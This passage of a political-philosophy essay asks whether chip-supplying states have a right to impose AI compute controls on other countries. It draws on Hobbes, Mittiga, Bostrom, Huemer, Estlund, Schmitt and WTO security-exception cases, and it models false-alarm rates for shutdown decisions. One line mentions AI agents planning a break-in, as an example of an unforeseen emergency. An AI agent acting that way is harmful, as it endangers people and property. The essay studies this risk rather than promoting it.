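If all the risks in the table were a million times smaller, their order would not change, so the rule would still require control by consent. But that control would lower the risk by only 1.2 in 100 million, which is 96 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If the chip shortage slowed medical care even slightly, it could easily kill more people than that.

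We could set a minimum probability for the principle to apply, much as Gardiner asks that the outcomes be realistic. This threshold would protect affected states from far-fetched claims about AI, but applying it to only one side of the argument would be unfair. If a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe is enough to justify control, the same chance of permanent abuse should be enough to count against it.

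Abuse and catastrophe also come in degrees, since a government might abuse its control of chips for five years or for five hundred. If catastrophe starts at fifty years of abuse, the rule treats fifty years as a harm that no benefit could outweigh and forty-nine as an ordinary one. Stefánsson argues that a vague boundary doesn't help, because the rule may then require us to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or may permit none of the options. He grants that human extinction may be an exception, because everyone dying might differ in kind from almost everyone dying.

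### When the two harms are not equally bad

The table lists an AI catastrophe and irreversible abuse as equally bad, which many people would reject. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to recover. People living under a tyranny that is predicted to be permanent may still love their families and enjoy parts of their lives, and the prediction could be wrong.

Let w be how bad the abuse is compared with the AI catastrophe, where w = 1 means equally bad. The weighted total is 3 + 1.5w for imposed control and 3.5 + 0.3w for consented control, and the two are equal when w is about 0.42. If abuse is half as bad as the catastrophe, the totals are 3.75 for imposed control and 3.65 for consented control, so consent is slightly better. If abuse is a tenth as bad, the totals are 3.15 and 3.53, so imposed control is clearly better.

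The argument for imposed control is therefore good if the catastrophe is extinction and the abuse is fairly mild domination. It is weaker if the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, because centuries of oppression for billions could be worse than that. If w is above 1.33, imposed control is worse than doing nothing.

Manson makes a similar complaint about Steel's treatment of climate change. Steel classes the harm to health, but not the cost of a carbon tax, as a catastrophe, and he does not explain how to compare catastrophes of different kinds. Some pairs of outcomes may have no exact ranking. We can say that extinction is worse than tyranny without being able to say whether it is twice or twenty times as bad, and in this example the answer matters.

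The officials in a supplier state who make the comparison also have a stake in it. They would hold the power, so they may find it hard to imagine abusing it or to feel how bad the abuse would be. People in affected states would suffer any abuse, and w would probably be higher if their governments helped choose it.

### How much compute controls reduce the risk

All these comparisons assume that control of AI compute lowers the risk of catastrophe. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Sastry and colleagues base their argument on the nature of the hardware, not on a record of catastrophes prevented. They add that policymakers have little experience of managing the unintended consequences of such control. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and regularly reviewing which technologies to control.

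Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold back superintelligence if states implemented it today. This is an expert judgement about an untested plan. They warn that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. The agreement also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms could offset the limits on chips.

Their estimates of delay are more modest. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. Such a delay lowers the risk, rather than just postponing it, only if people use the time to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

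It would be very difficult to measure directly whether compute controls reduce the risk of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't compare how often catastrophes occur with and without controls. They can measure how many chips a restricted developer obtains and how far its models lag behind, but a developer with fewer chips isn't necessarily safer. It might take more risks to catch up, or spend less on testing.

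In the illustrative example, imposed control has to remove more than 1.5 points of the 5% risk, or 30% of it, to be better than doing nothing. If it removed only a fifth, the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall to 4%, but the supplier states would have raised the total risk to 5.5%. Consented control would only have to remove more than 0.3 points, so it could be much less effective and still be worth having.

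## Whether preventing catastrophe gives a right to rule

Necessity, supreme emergency and precaution can justify single acts, but a standing licensing regime also needs a right to rule. Some political theories seem to supply that right, because they start from the idea that protection is the first thing people need from politics. That idea easily leads to the claim that whoever can protect people has authority over them.

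The political theorist Ross Mittiga defends a related, more careful idea about climate change in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021). Applied to AI compute, the argument would be as follows.

1. A government has no right to rule unless it keeps people safe.
2. When safety conflicts with consent and rights, safety comes first.
3. Only the supplier states can keep people safe from an AI catastrophe.
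4. Therefore the supplier states have a right to rule over AI compute everywhere.

The conclusion does not follow, because premise 1 makes safety a necessary condition of the right to rule, not a sufficient one, just as steady hands are necessary but not sufficient for being a good surgeon.

### Hobbes and the first political question

Hobbes came closest to thinking that keeping people safe is enough to give a ruler the right to rule. In *Leviathan* (1651) he grants that a ruler with unlimited power may persecute the innocent, but he thinks the perpetual war people would face without one is much worse. He concludes that they should accept any power that can end that war, and must obey it unless obeying would kill them.

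Mittiga points out that Hobbes does not make clear who can judge whether the ruler is still protecting anyone. Hobbes says only a greater power can check the ruler, and often suggests this power may be God alone. A state that thought chip controls were endangering its hospitals would also have nobody to appeal to.

Even Hobbes thought that a conqueror gains a right to rule the defeated only when they submit to him, although submission out of fear counts. He also did not propose a ruler over all states. He thought that states live in a posture of war towards one another, but that this causes less misery than war between individuals, because each state still protects its own subjects' work. A defender of compute control can answer that AI changes this, since an accident in one country might kill people in all of them. The answer has some force, but at most it shows that states need a common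 ruler, not which ruler, and on Hobbes's account they would still have to submit to it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called securing order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first" political question, because a society has to answer it before any other. He thinks safety is necessary for legitimacy but not always sufficient, because rulers must also use their power in ways that the people under it can accept. In Hobbes's time, an end to the civil war may have been enough, while most people today also expect rights and a vote.

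Williams adds that a government must not itself become the terror it was supposed to end. He also thinks that people's acceptance of a ruler doesn't count if the ruler's own coercion produced it. India, for example, has joined Pax Silica, the US-led technology coalition. If it signed because it feared losing access to American chips, Hobbes could still treat the signature as submission, but Williams could not treat it as acceptance.

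### Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy

Mittiga builds on Williams's idea by distinguishing foundational from contingent legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its citizens safe and has the power to go on doing so. This includes securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable catastrophes and repelling invaders. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that are, in principle, acceptable to everyone subject to it. What counts as acceptable has changed over time. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer thought a ruler had to be able to trace his ancestry to Adam, while today the standard is usually some mixture of democracy, consent and basic rights.

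A government can ordinarily provide both, but they may conflict in an emergency. Mittiga then gives priority to safety, because people have to survive before they can live well. His examples are the restrictions on movement during COVID-19 and Abraham Lincoln's suspension of constitutional rights in the American Civil War. For climate change, he thinks a government might justifiably restrict meat, censor climate denial, bar candidates with close ties to polluting industries, or overturn a referendum that rejected a carbon tax. Any such measure would have to be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working and go no further than the danger required.

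Mittiga presents this as a warning, not an endorsement. He argues that people who dislike the prospect of legitimate authoritarian power should prevent the emergencies that would call for it. He leaves open whether authoritarian governments handle climate change better. He also denies that climate action alone makes a fully authoritarian regime legitimate, though he thinks this might change if, some decades from now, only completely abandoning liberal democracy could prevent collapse.

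Mittiga's theory does not establish that a supplier state has a right to rule. Such a right includes a claim to obedience, and Mittiga sets aside the question of whether people must obey a legitimate government. He also thinks that a government should at least not undermine its own future security. A supplier state that lets its companies race to build systems they cannot control may be doing so, which would put its legitimacy in doubt even at home.

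### The replies to Mittiga

Brinkmann (2025) challenges the distinction itself in a review of Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, published under the same title. Brinkmann observes that every society lives with some crime, unrest and other risks. How much of these people will tolerate depends on what they find acceptable, so it belongs to contingent legitimacy. If Brinkmann is right, a government can't put safety first and ask about acceptability later, because it has to know what people accept before it knows what counts as safe.

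One country might tolerate a small risk of catastrophe from AI for the sake of new medicines, and another might not. When a supplier state sets the acceptable risk for both, it is making the kind of choice for which consent matters most. The objection that others haven't consented weakens as the danger grows, since reasonable people will disagree about accepting a 0.1% chance of extinction, but almost nobody would accept a 50% chance.

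Brinkmann's second objection concerns Bangladesh, whose government may want to protect its citizens from climate change but lacks the power. By Mittiga's formula that government is illegitimate, even though it did little to cause the danger. The result is even odder for AI, because hardly any state could prevent a catastrophe that begins in another country's data centre. Affected states that could not prevent it would be illegitimate, including the best-governed democracies. It makes more sense to require only that a government do what it can. An affected state that enforces safety rules at home and offers to join a treaty then keeps its authority, so a supplier state cannot claim to be replacing an illegitimate government.

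Mittiga and his critics also disagree about whether suspending democracy would make anyone safer. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Lazar and Wallace claim that democracies deal with climate change better than authoritarian regimes do, though Wallace grants in Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis* that democracies are still not doing enough. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga answers that there is no good evidence either way. He adds that he is not recommending the authoritarian option and would rather see disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal powers. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that the authoritarian view they attack is a straw man.

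Others reject the choice between democracy and authoritarian rule. Ellis (2025), in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, objects that there are alternatives besides authoritarian rule and democracy as it now exists. Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, doubt that regime type is the main constraint, because industries that profit from carbon can capture either type. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* goes further and uses Mittiga's own terms against him, arguing that Western states fail to protect people because they lack contingent legitimacy, so the remedy is more democracy.

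That last argument may be too optimistic about voters, who have rejected carbon taxes several times. But the point about industry applies well to AI. If the obstacle to safety is a supplier state's reluctance to restrain its own companies, overriding the consent of affected states does not make it more willing to do so.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Mittiga writes about the government of one country, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns the whole world and so looks like a better basis for controlling AI compute. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

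According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
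- States have no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
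| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, so even people who cooperate well go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though this is a weak protection |

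AI could produce most of the types of vulnerability Bostrom describes. A model that helped anyone design a pathogen would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligent AI as an example of Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Bostrom thinks that restricting research or changing people's motives would give only partial protection, and that a general solution needs both preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme example of preventive policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for signs of an attack. Global governance would force unwilling states to monitor their citizens. He likens these states to failed states that shelter pirates.

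Bostrom does not recommend this world. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance and world government, and that this reason is stronger the likelier the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves open whether it is true, says that he has left out most of the arguments against such powers, and does not judge the overall balance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

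Defenders of compute control might quote Bostrom's remark that, as far as his vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone in a sufficiently dire emergency. But he also says that this capacity need not include the ability to act by fully legitimate means. He is describing what would stabilise the world, and leaves open whether the superpower would have any right to impose one.

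A chip regime run by a few states would probably also fail as Bostrom's remedy. In a Type 2a race, the supplier states are among the powerful actors with dangerous incentives, and power over other countries does not remove those incentives. Moreover, his argument supports policing acts that a very large majority condemns, such as releasing a plague, but not acts such as training a weather model or building a foundry.

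Bostrom's point about timing is harder to answer. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the means of control may have to exist beforehand. However, he suggests governments could build them and hold them in reserve. He also discusses designs in which several independent parties must give permission before a surveillance system can operate, partly to reduce the risk of permanent abuse. If such a design were applied to AI compute, affected states could be among the parties whose permission is required.

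### Huemer's intrusive state

Michael Huemer, a philosopher with libertarian sympathies, reluctantly reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). Like Bostrom, he multiplies small risks by the number of future lives, and he calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

He then argues that technology keeps letting people do more with less money and skill, and that people can misuse almost all of it. He concludes that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and that, since people are so diverse, someone will. A rough calculation supports him. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to do it, the probability that at least one would want to is about 99.97%.

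Huemer's first option is to control only the most dangerous technologies, but he fears we won't be able to identify them all in advance. The second is to build defences, but he thinks it usually takes fewer resources to destroy things than to protect them. The third would require watching everyone constantly. He leaves the fourth blank and asks readers to fill it in.

Despite the title, Huemer says he is not really arguing for tyranny, only for "a pretty intrusive state", and that the monitoring should apply especially to government officials. When a reader objected that states have been the best means of destroying whole peoples, Huemer agreed, but replied that this does not solve the problem of dangerous individuals.

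His argument gives supplier states no special position. It depends on how many people can access a dangerous technology, regardless of country, so it applies equally to American and Brazilian laboratories. If officials need watching more than anyone, then so do the officials who license chips for the world, and affected states have no way to watch them.

### Ruling people who are not your subjects

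Hobbes, Williams and Mittiga all ask what a government owes the people it already governs. For Mittiga, foundational legitimacy comes from protecting citizens. Protecting Americans from an AI catastrophe would help make the United States government legitimate for Americans. Indonesians have their own government, which owes them protection. Brinkmann remarks that Mittiga's theory leaves it unclear how states should treat one another, which a supplier state would need to know.

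A government's duty to protect its citizens may count against its claim to rule foreigners. Suppose two licensing rules would lower the risk of extinction equally, but one slows American companies and the other denies chips to fifty poorer countries. Everyone shares the interest in survival, but a government that answers only to American voters has a reason to choose the second rule. The better it serves its own citizens, the less other people can rely on it to share the burdens fairly.

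A defender could reply that the world's computer users are already subjects in practice, because American rules determine what they can do. That may be true, but subjects have claims on their rulers. If Williams's standard applies, the supplier state has to use its power in ways that these users can accept. Calling them subjects therefore gives the state more duties without showing that it has a right to rule.

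Military occupation is a closer precedent for protecting foreigners. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army that occupies foreign territory must restore public order and safety as far as it can, and must respect local laws unless absolutely prevented. The occupier does not become sovereign. It gets only limited authority to administer the territory, even when its army has displaced the local government and it is the only source of order. Most states affected by control of AI compute, by contrast, have working governments.

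### The luck of holding a chokepoint

If the ability to protect people gave a right to rule them, the right would belong to whoever controlled a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips. The Netherlands controls one because a Dutch company, ASML, succeeded at a very difficult kind of engineering. ASML's success gives the Dutch government no special wisdom about AI and no mandate from people elsewhere.

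The principle that ability gives authority also has consequences its defenders would probably reject. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so Taiwan could refuse to supply American developers until they followed Taiwanese safety rules. Under the principle, Americans would then have a duty to obey Taiwan. If Chinese companies came to lead the industry, the right to rule would move to Beijing, even if nobody in the affected states had changed their views.

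A state's unique ability to protect others sometimes results from power as well as luck. A gang that stops villagers from hiring guards can truthfully say that only the gang can protect them. Supplier states are not gangs, and they may have good reasons to restrict sales of chip-making machines. But these restrictions help explain why nobody else can provide the protection, so supplier states can't justify being in charge by citing their unique position as if they had no part in creating it.

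Many states began in conquest, and parents have authority over children who never chose them, but neither case justifies controlling compute without the consent of affected states. Citizens of a state with a violent past can now vote, sue and stand for office, and these are better reasons to accept its authority than how it began. The compute regimes now in place give affected states no vote. Parents' authority ends when their children grow up, and affected states are not in the position of children.

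### Someone must act, and only they can

The best defence of the supplier states appeals to the need for someone to take charge. The philosopher David Estlund describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders the unhurt passengers to help the injured. One passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong, and that the passenger therefore has a duty to obey her, just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

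This not only justifies her own acts but also gives other people a duty to obey her. It also answers the objection about luck, since she doesn't need to be the wisest person on the plane. It is enough that she is there and can organise the rescue, and that people will die if nobody does. A defender can say the same of the supplier states. If a catastrophe is close and only they can prevent it, an affected state would be wrong to refuse consent, so its refusal doesn't count.

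But the passenger's refusal is wrong only because the attendant's instructions are sensible and the burden on him is fair. If she told him to move a man with a broken neck, against the advice of a doctor on board, he could rightly refuse. He would also have a reasonable complaint if she made him carry stretchers while her friends rested. An affected state has similar grounds for refusing if it reasonably doubts that a control will work, or if the supplier state's own companies are exempt.

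The attendant's authority also ends when the ambulances arrive. She has it partly because nobody expected the crash. If everyone had known for years that the plane might crash, the passengers could have decided in advance who would be in charge.

The claim that only the supplier states can act is ambiguous too. Suppose one engineer has the only key to the gates of a dam. The towns downstream can still decide together how high the water should rise before she opens them. If a flood comes and there is no time to consult anyone, she may have to use her own judgement. Similarly, only the supplier states can stop the supply of new advanced chips, but other states can help write the rules for stopping it.

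The defence therefore gives the supplier state only a narrow authority. It lasts while the danger is close and covers only instructions that are likely to work and that the supplier state also imposes on itself. If the supplier state shuts down a foreign data centre and tells the host government to keep it off until engineers have deleted a stolen model, the host should obey. If the supplier state orders the host a year later not to build a foundry, the host has no duty to obey, though it may have good reasons of its own not to build one.

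## Who decides that an emergency exists

In Estlund's plane crash example, everyone can see that the plane has crashed, so nobody disputes the flight attendant's reason for taking charge. In an AI emergency, the evidence might be a test result that only a few engineers and officials have read, and everyone else would have to trust them. All the emergency arguments therefore need a declarer, the person or body that decides whether an emergency exists. The declarer may also be the one who gains power from the decision.

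### Schmitt's sovereign and the Roman dictator

Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning a danger so extreme that ordinary law cannot deal with it. He reasoned that no legislature can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to judge whether a present danger is one. Whoever makes that judgement can suspend the law and is therefore the highest authority in the state, whatever powers the parliament and the courts have on paper.

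Schmitt's claim that the law cannot specify every emergency in advance is hard to deny. Ten years ago no legislator could have drafted a rule about AI agents that plan a break-in on a message board. But the person who recognises an emergency need not run the response, just as a football referee awards a penalty but does not take it. Schmitt could answer that if the two disagree, one must have the last word, and that this one is the real sovereign. Yet a constitution can work for centuries without settling who would win.

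Schmitt's definition also identifies only who has power. If the United States can decide that an AI emergency exists and cut off Brazil's chips, it acts as a sovereign over Brazil by his definition. Brazilians could accept that description and make it their main complaint.

Legal scholars still disagree about whether governments should stay within the law in an emergency. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* describes one camp that wants constitutions to grant emergency powers and limit them, and another that thinks a serious crisis calls for action outside the law.

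*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) uses the Roman Republic as a model for separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to respond to it. When a grave danger arose, the Senate advised the consuls, the two highest officials, to name a dictator. A consul could not name himself. The dictator commanded almost without appeal, but only for a particular task and for at most six months. The consuls had to take his orders, so they lost power by declaring an emergency and had little reason to exaggerate one.

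Modern democracies more often pass an ordinary statute that gives the government special powers for a time. The legislature then declares the emergency and ministers use the powers, though this separation is weaker when one party controls both the legislature and the government. France's constitution departs further from the Roman separation of these roles. Under Article 16, the president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, but he decides alone and holds the powers himself. Rulers who declare their own emergencies have a poor record, which the next section examines.

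The Roman design protected only the people who had a part in it. The early senators and consuls came mostly from patrician families, and the historian Livy describes patricians who wanted a dictator to frighten plebeians who refused to enlist. Supplier states that copied the design could repeat this fault. If Washington declared AI emergencies and the Dutch government held the remote switch, each would restrain the other, but Indonesia, like the plebeians, would have no part in the arrangement and no protection from it.

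### Trade law's security exception

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed in the GATT, its main treaty on trade in goods, not to restrict exports by quota or licence. A supplier state that refuses to license chips therefore needs an exception, and the obvious one is Article XXI. Under this article a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action

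- relates to nuclear materials,
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military, or
- takes place in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

The US government regards Article XXI as self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. On this view, the WTO cannot review a state's claim that an emergency exists.

No WTO panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From January 2016, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the panel's report. Russia argued that invoking Article XXI put its measures beyond review. The United States, a third party in the dispute, supported that reading, although it was imposing sanctions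 on Russia at the time.

The panel disagreed. It read "which it considers" as letting a state judge whether an action was necessary, but not whether the state was in one of the three situations, which is a matter of fact. Similarly, if a company lets its staff work from home "when they consider it necessary, during a rail strike", each employee can judge whether she needs to stay at home, but not whether there is a strike. If a state could decide for itself whether it was in one of the three situations, listing them would limit nothing.

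The panel then defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough. The panel also cited the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate warned that too wide an exception would "permit anything under the sun". He added that in wartime a state must decide for itself what its security interests are, so Americans can still quote him in support of part of their view.

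Russia won anyway because the panel found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was an emergency and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach. The panel declined to assign responsibility for the conflict, so Russia could rely on an emergency that its own invasion had created. A plea of necessity under Article 25 would have failed because Russia had caused the emergency. If panels treat AI the same way, the United States could rely on a danger that its own companies had increased.

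The plausibility test does limit states to some extent. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. But it found no plausible link between that emergency and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs that President Trump had imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018 on grounds of national security, in disputes with Norway, China, Switzerland and Turkey (S&P Global, 2022). The panels did not find that he had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The Office of the US Trade Representative replied that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review issues of national security (USTR, 2022). The Biden administration said it did not intend to lift the tariffs, according to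 AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*.

The rulings had no legal effect either. Kobayashi (2024), in a Japanese commentary on the Chinese case, writes that the United States appealed "into the void", so WTO members never adopted the report. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed, for the 102nd time, to fill the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

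China's complaint against the US chip controls (DS615) has not reached a panel. China asked for consultations on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Under WTO rules, the state that receives a complaint decides whether other members have enough interest in it to join the talks. Taipei Times (2023) reports that the United States let Taiwan join and turned Russia away. A complainant can ask for a panel if consultations have not settled the dispute within 60 days, but USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending and records no panel. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China's commerce ministry was still objecting at press briefings to controls "in the name of national security".

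China may have stopped there because the United States could block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. China may also not want a strict ruling, since it restricts its own rare earth exports on security grounds. The Netherlands could not escape a ruling on lithography machines as easily, because the European Union and China both belong to a separate arrangement under which members arbitrate appeals among themselves.

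Article XXI would fit some chip controls much better than others. A state that refuses to sell chips to a foreign army's suppliers can use the clause on military goods, which does not require an emergency. The danger of an AI accident is harder to fit, because it need not involve any tension between states. Article XX of the GATT, which covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, is more suitable, but it is not self-judging, and it forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions on trade. A supplier state that really wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and applied the same rules to everyone, could defend itself under Article XX without claiming to be the only judge.

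### The president, the Security Council and the WHO

In the United States, the president declares national emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define "emergency", he issues a proclamation and names the statutes whose powers he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers. This is almost the reverse of the Roman design, because the person who declares the emergency gains the powers and largely controls when they end.

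The economic powers that presidents most often use under the Act cover only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. A president who declared an AI emergency could therefore act more easily against a company in Jakarta than against one in San Francisco, even if the San Francisco company were more dangerous.

The Commerce Department issues the chip rules under an ordinary statute from 2018, so they do not need an emergency declaration. Before then, US export controls had depended for most of 17 years on an emergency that President George W. Bush declared in 2001 because the previous statute had expired. Congress could have ended that emergency at any time by passing a new law.

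On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that this changed no law, because only the president can make such a declaration. No vote followed. Sanders' bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders).

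Sanders asked Congress to act and claimed no powers for himself, so in that respect he was more like a Roman senator than a president. But he used the word "emergency" very broadly. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction, and of job losses and threats to privacy and children's well-being. On the last-chance reading, extinction could be an emergency, but job losses that build up over several years are a chronic danger.

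On paper, American state governments can also declare an emergency. Thirty-five state constitutions have clauses that let the legislature keep the government running after a disaster. In *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, Frazier (2024) notes that courts have rarely had to decide which events trigger these clauses, and he wants lawyers to settle this before an AI emergency occurs.

The United Nations Security Council comes closest to having the power to declare a global emergency. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, and it can then order measures that bind every UN member. The threat does not need to involve an aggressor, as when the Council found in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Council orders also have a basis in consent that the US chip rules lack, because UN members agreed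 by treaty to carry them out and the General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. The Council will therefore probably never declare that American or Chinese AI companies are the emergency. It could more easily agree on controls for everyone else, and these would be little better for the affected states than the controls they face now. Taiwan, though a supplier state, has no UN seat.

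The World Health Organization (WHO) separates the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it more completely than Rome did. Its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. He first takes advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts and hears from the country where the outbreak began, but he does not need either to agree. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine members of the committee opposed it and six supported it. A declaration gives him almost no power, since he can only issue recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

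An AI agency on this model could declare an emergency but could not switch off any chips. That removes much of the temptation to declare one falsely, but it does not restrain the states that control chips. During COVID-19, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice. Critics have also accused the WHO of exaggerating a mild flu in 2009 and of declaring the Ebola emergency months late in 2014.

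An international body may also decide too slowly. The WHO's committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. If thieves have stolen a model and are about to copy it, eight days may be too long, and a government that can stop them would have to act before justifying itself.

### Making states answer for their claims

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to hold such governments accountable. They discuss attacks on states that might become dangerous, for example by acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They think preventive force can be justified if it protects people's basic rights, but no state should decide this alone.

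Under Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's scheme for the preventive use of force, a state that wants to act brings its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators find that the danger was not real, the state faces penalties, such as paying for the damage. States that oppose the action may have to share its costs if it turns out to have been justified. If the Council blocks a good proposal, the state can take it to a coalition of democracies that follows similar rules.

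The scheme gives a government a reason to be honest, because it must pay for the damage if the danger turns out not to be real. A government that privately puts the chance of a real danger at 10% will hesitate if it expects to pay nine times out of ten. The payment may not deter a very rich state, though. A coalition of democracies could also consist of the supplier states, since all four of the main ones would qualify.

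Buchanan and Keohane's scheme also needs something for investigators to find. They can check whether a data centre that a supplier state shut down really held a stolen model, but not whether ten years of licensing prevented a catastrophe. The scheme therefore suits single acts much better than standing control. (The section on limiting conditions covers review after a declaration more generally.)

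### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every government is honest, several governments that can each act alone will act too often. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people can each take the same risky step, and each estimates how much good it would do on balance. Some will guess too high and others too low. The step happens if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides.

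Suppose five states can each shut down a foreign data centre. When there is no emergency, each state has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking there is one. If any state may act alone, the data centre stays open only when all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other 41% of the time, at least one state shuts it down needlessly.

The other rows of the table show what happens if more states must agree.

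| States that must agree | False alarms | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A majority of the five states would raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real emergencies than a single state deciding alone, which would have a 10% false alarm rate and miss 20% of real emergencies. Unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of real emergencies, because one mistaken state can block the other four.

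False alarms matter more when real emergencies are rare. If one suspicion in a hundred is real, about 2% of shutdowns are justified when any one state may act, compared with about 53% when three states must agree.

Someone might still prefer to let any one state act alone, because missing a real emergency could mean extinction while a false alarm means a few days without computers. The table partly supports this argument. If one suspicion in a hundred is real, letting any one state act alone is the best rule when a missed emergency is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. When it is between about 140 and 5,000 times as bad, two states should have to agree, and when it is between about 4 and 140 times as bad, three should.

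How much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm depends on what the false alarm could lead to. If one mistaken shutdown in a thousand started a war as bad as the catastrophe that shutdowns are meant to prevent, a missed emergency would be at most 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and two states should have to agree. If one in a hundred did, three states should have to agree. Requiring few states to agree therefore makes sense for a shutdown that engineers can reverse the next day and that no rival will mistake for an attack, but much less sense for disabling the data centres of a nuclear power.

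The supply of new chips already works by the one-state rule, since any of the four main supplier states can disrupt it by refusing to do its part. With the same error rates, at least one of the four would raise a false alarm 34% of the time.

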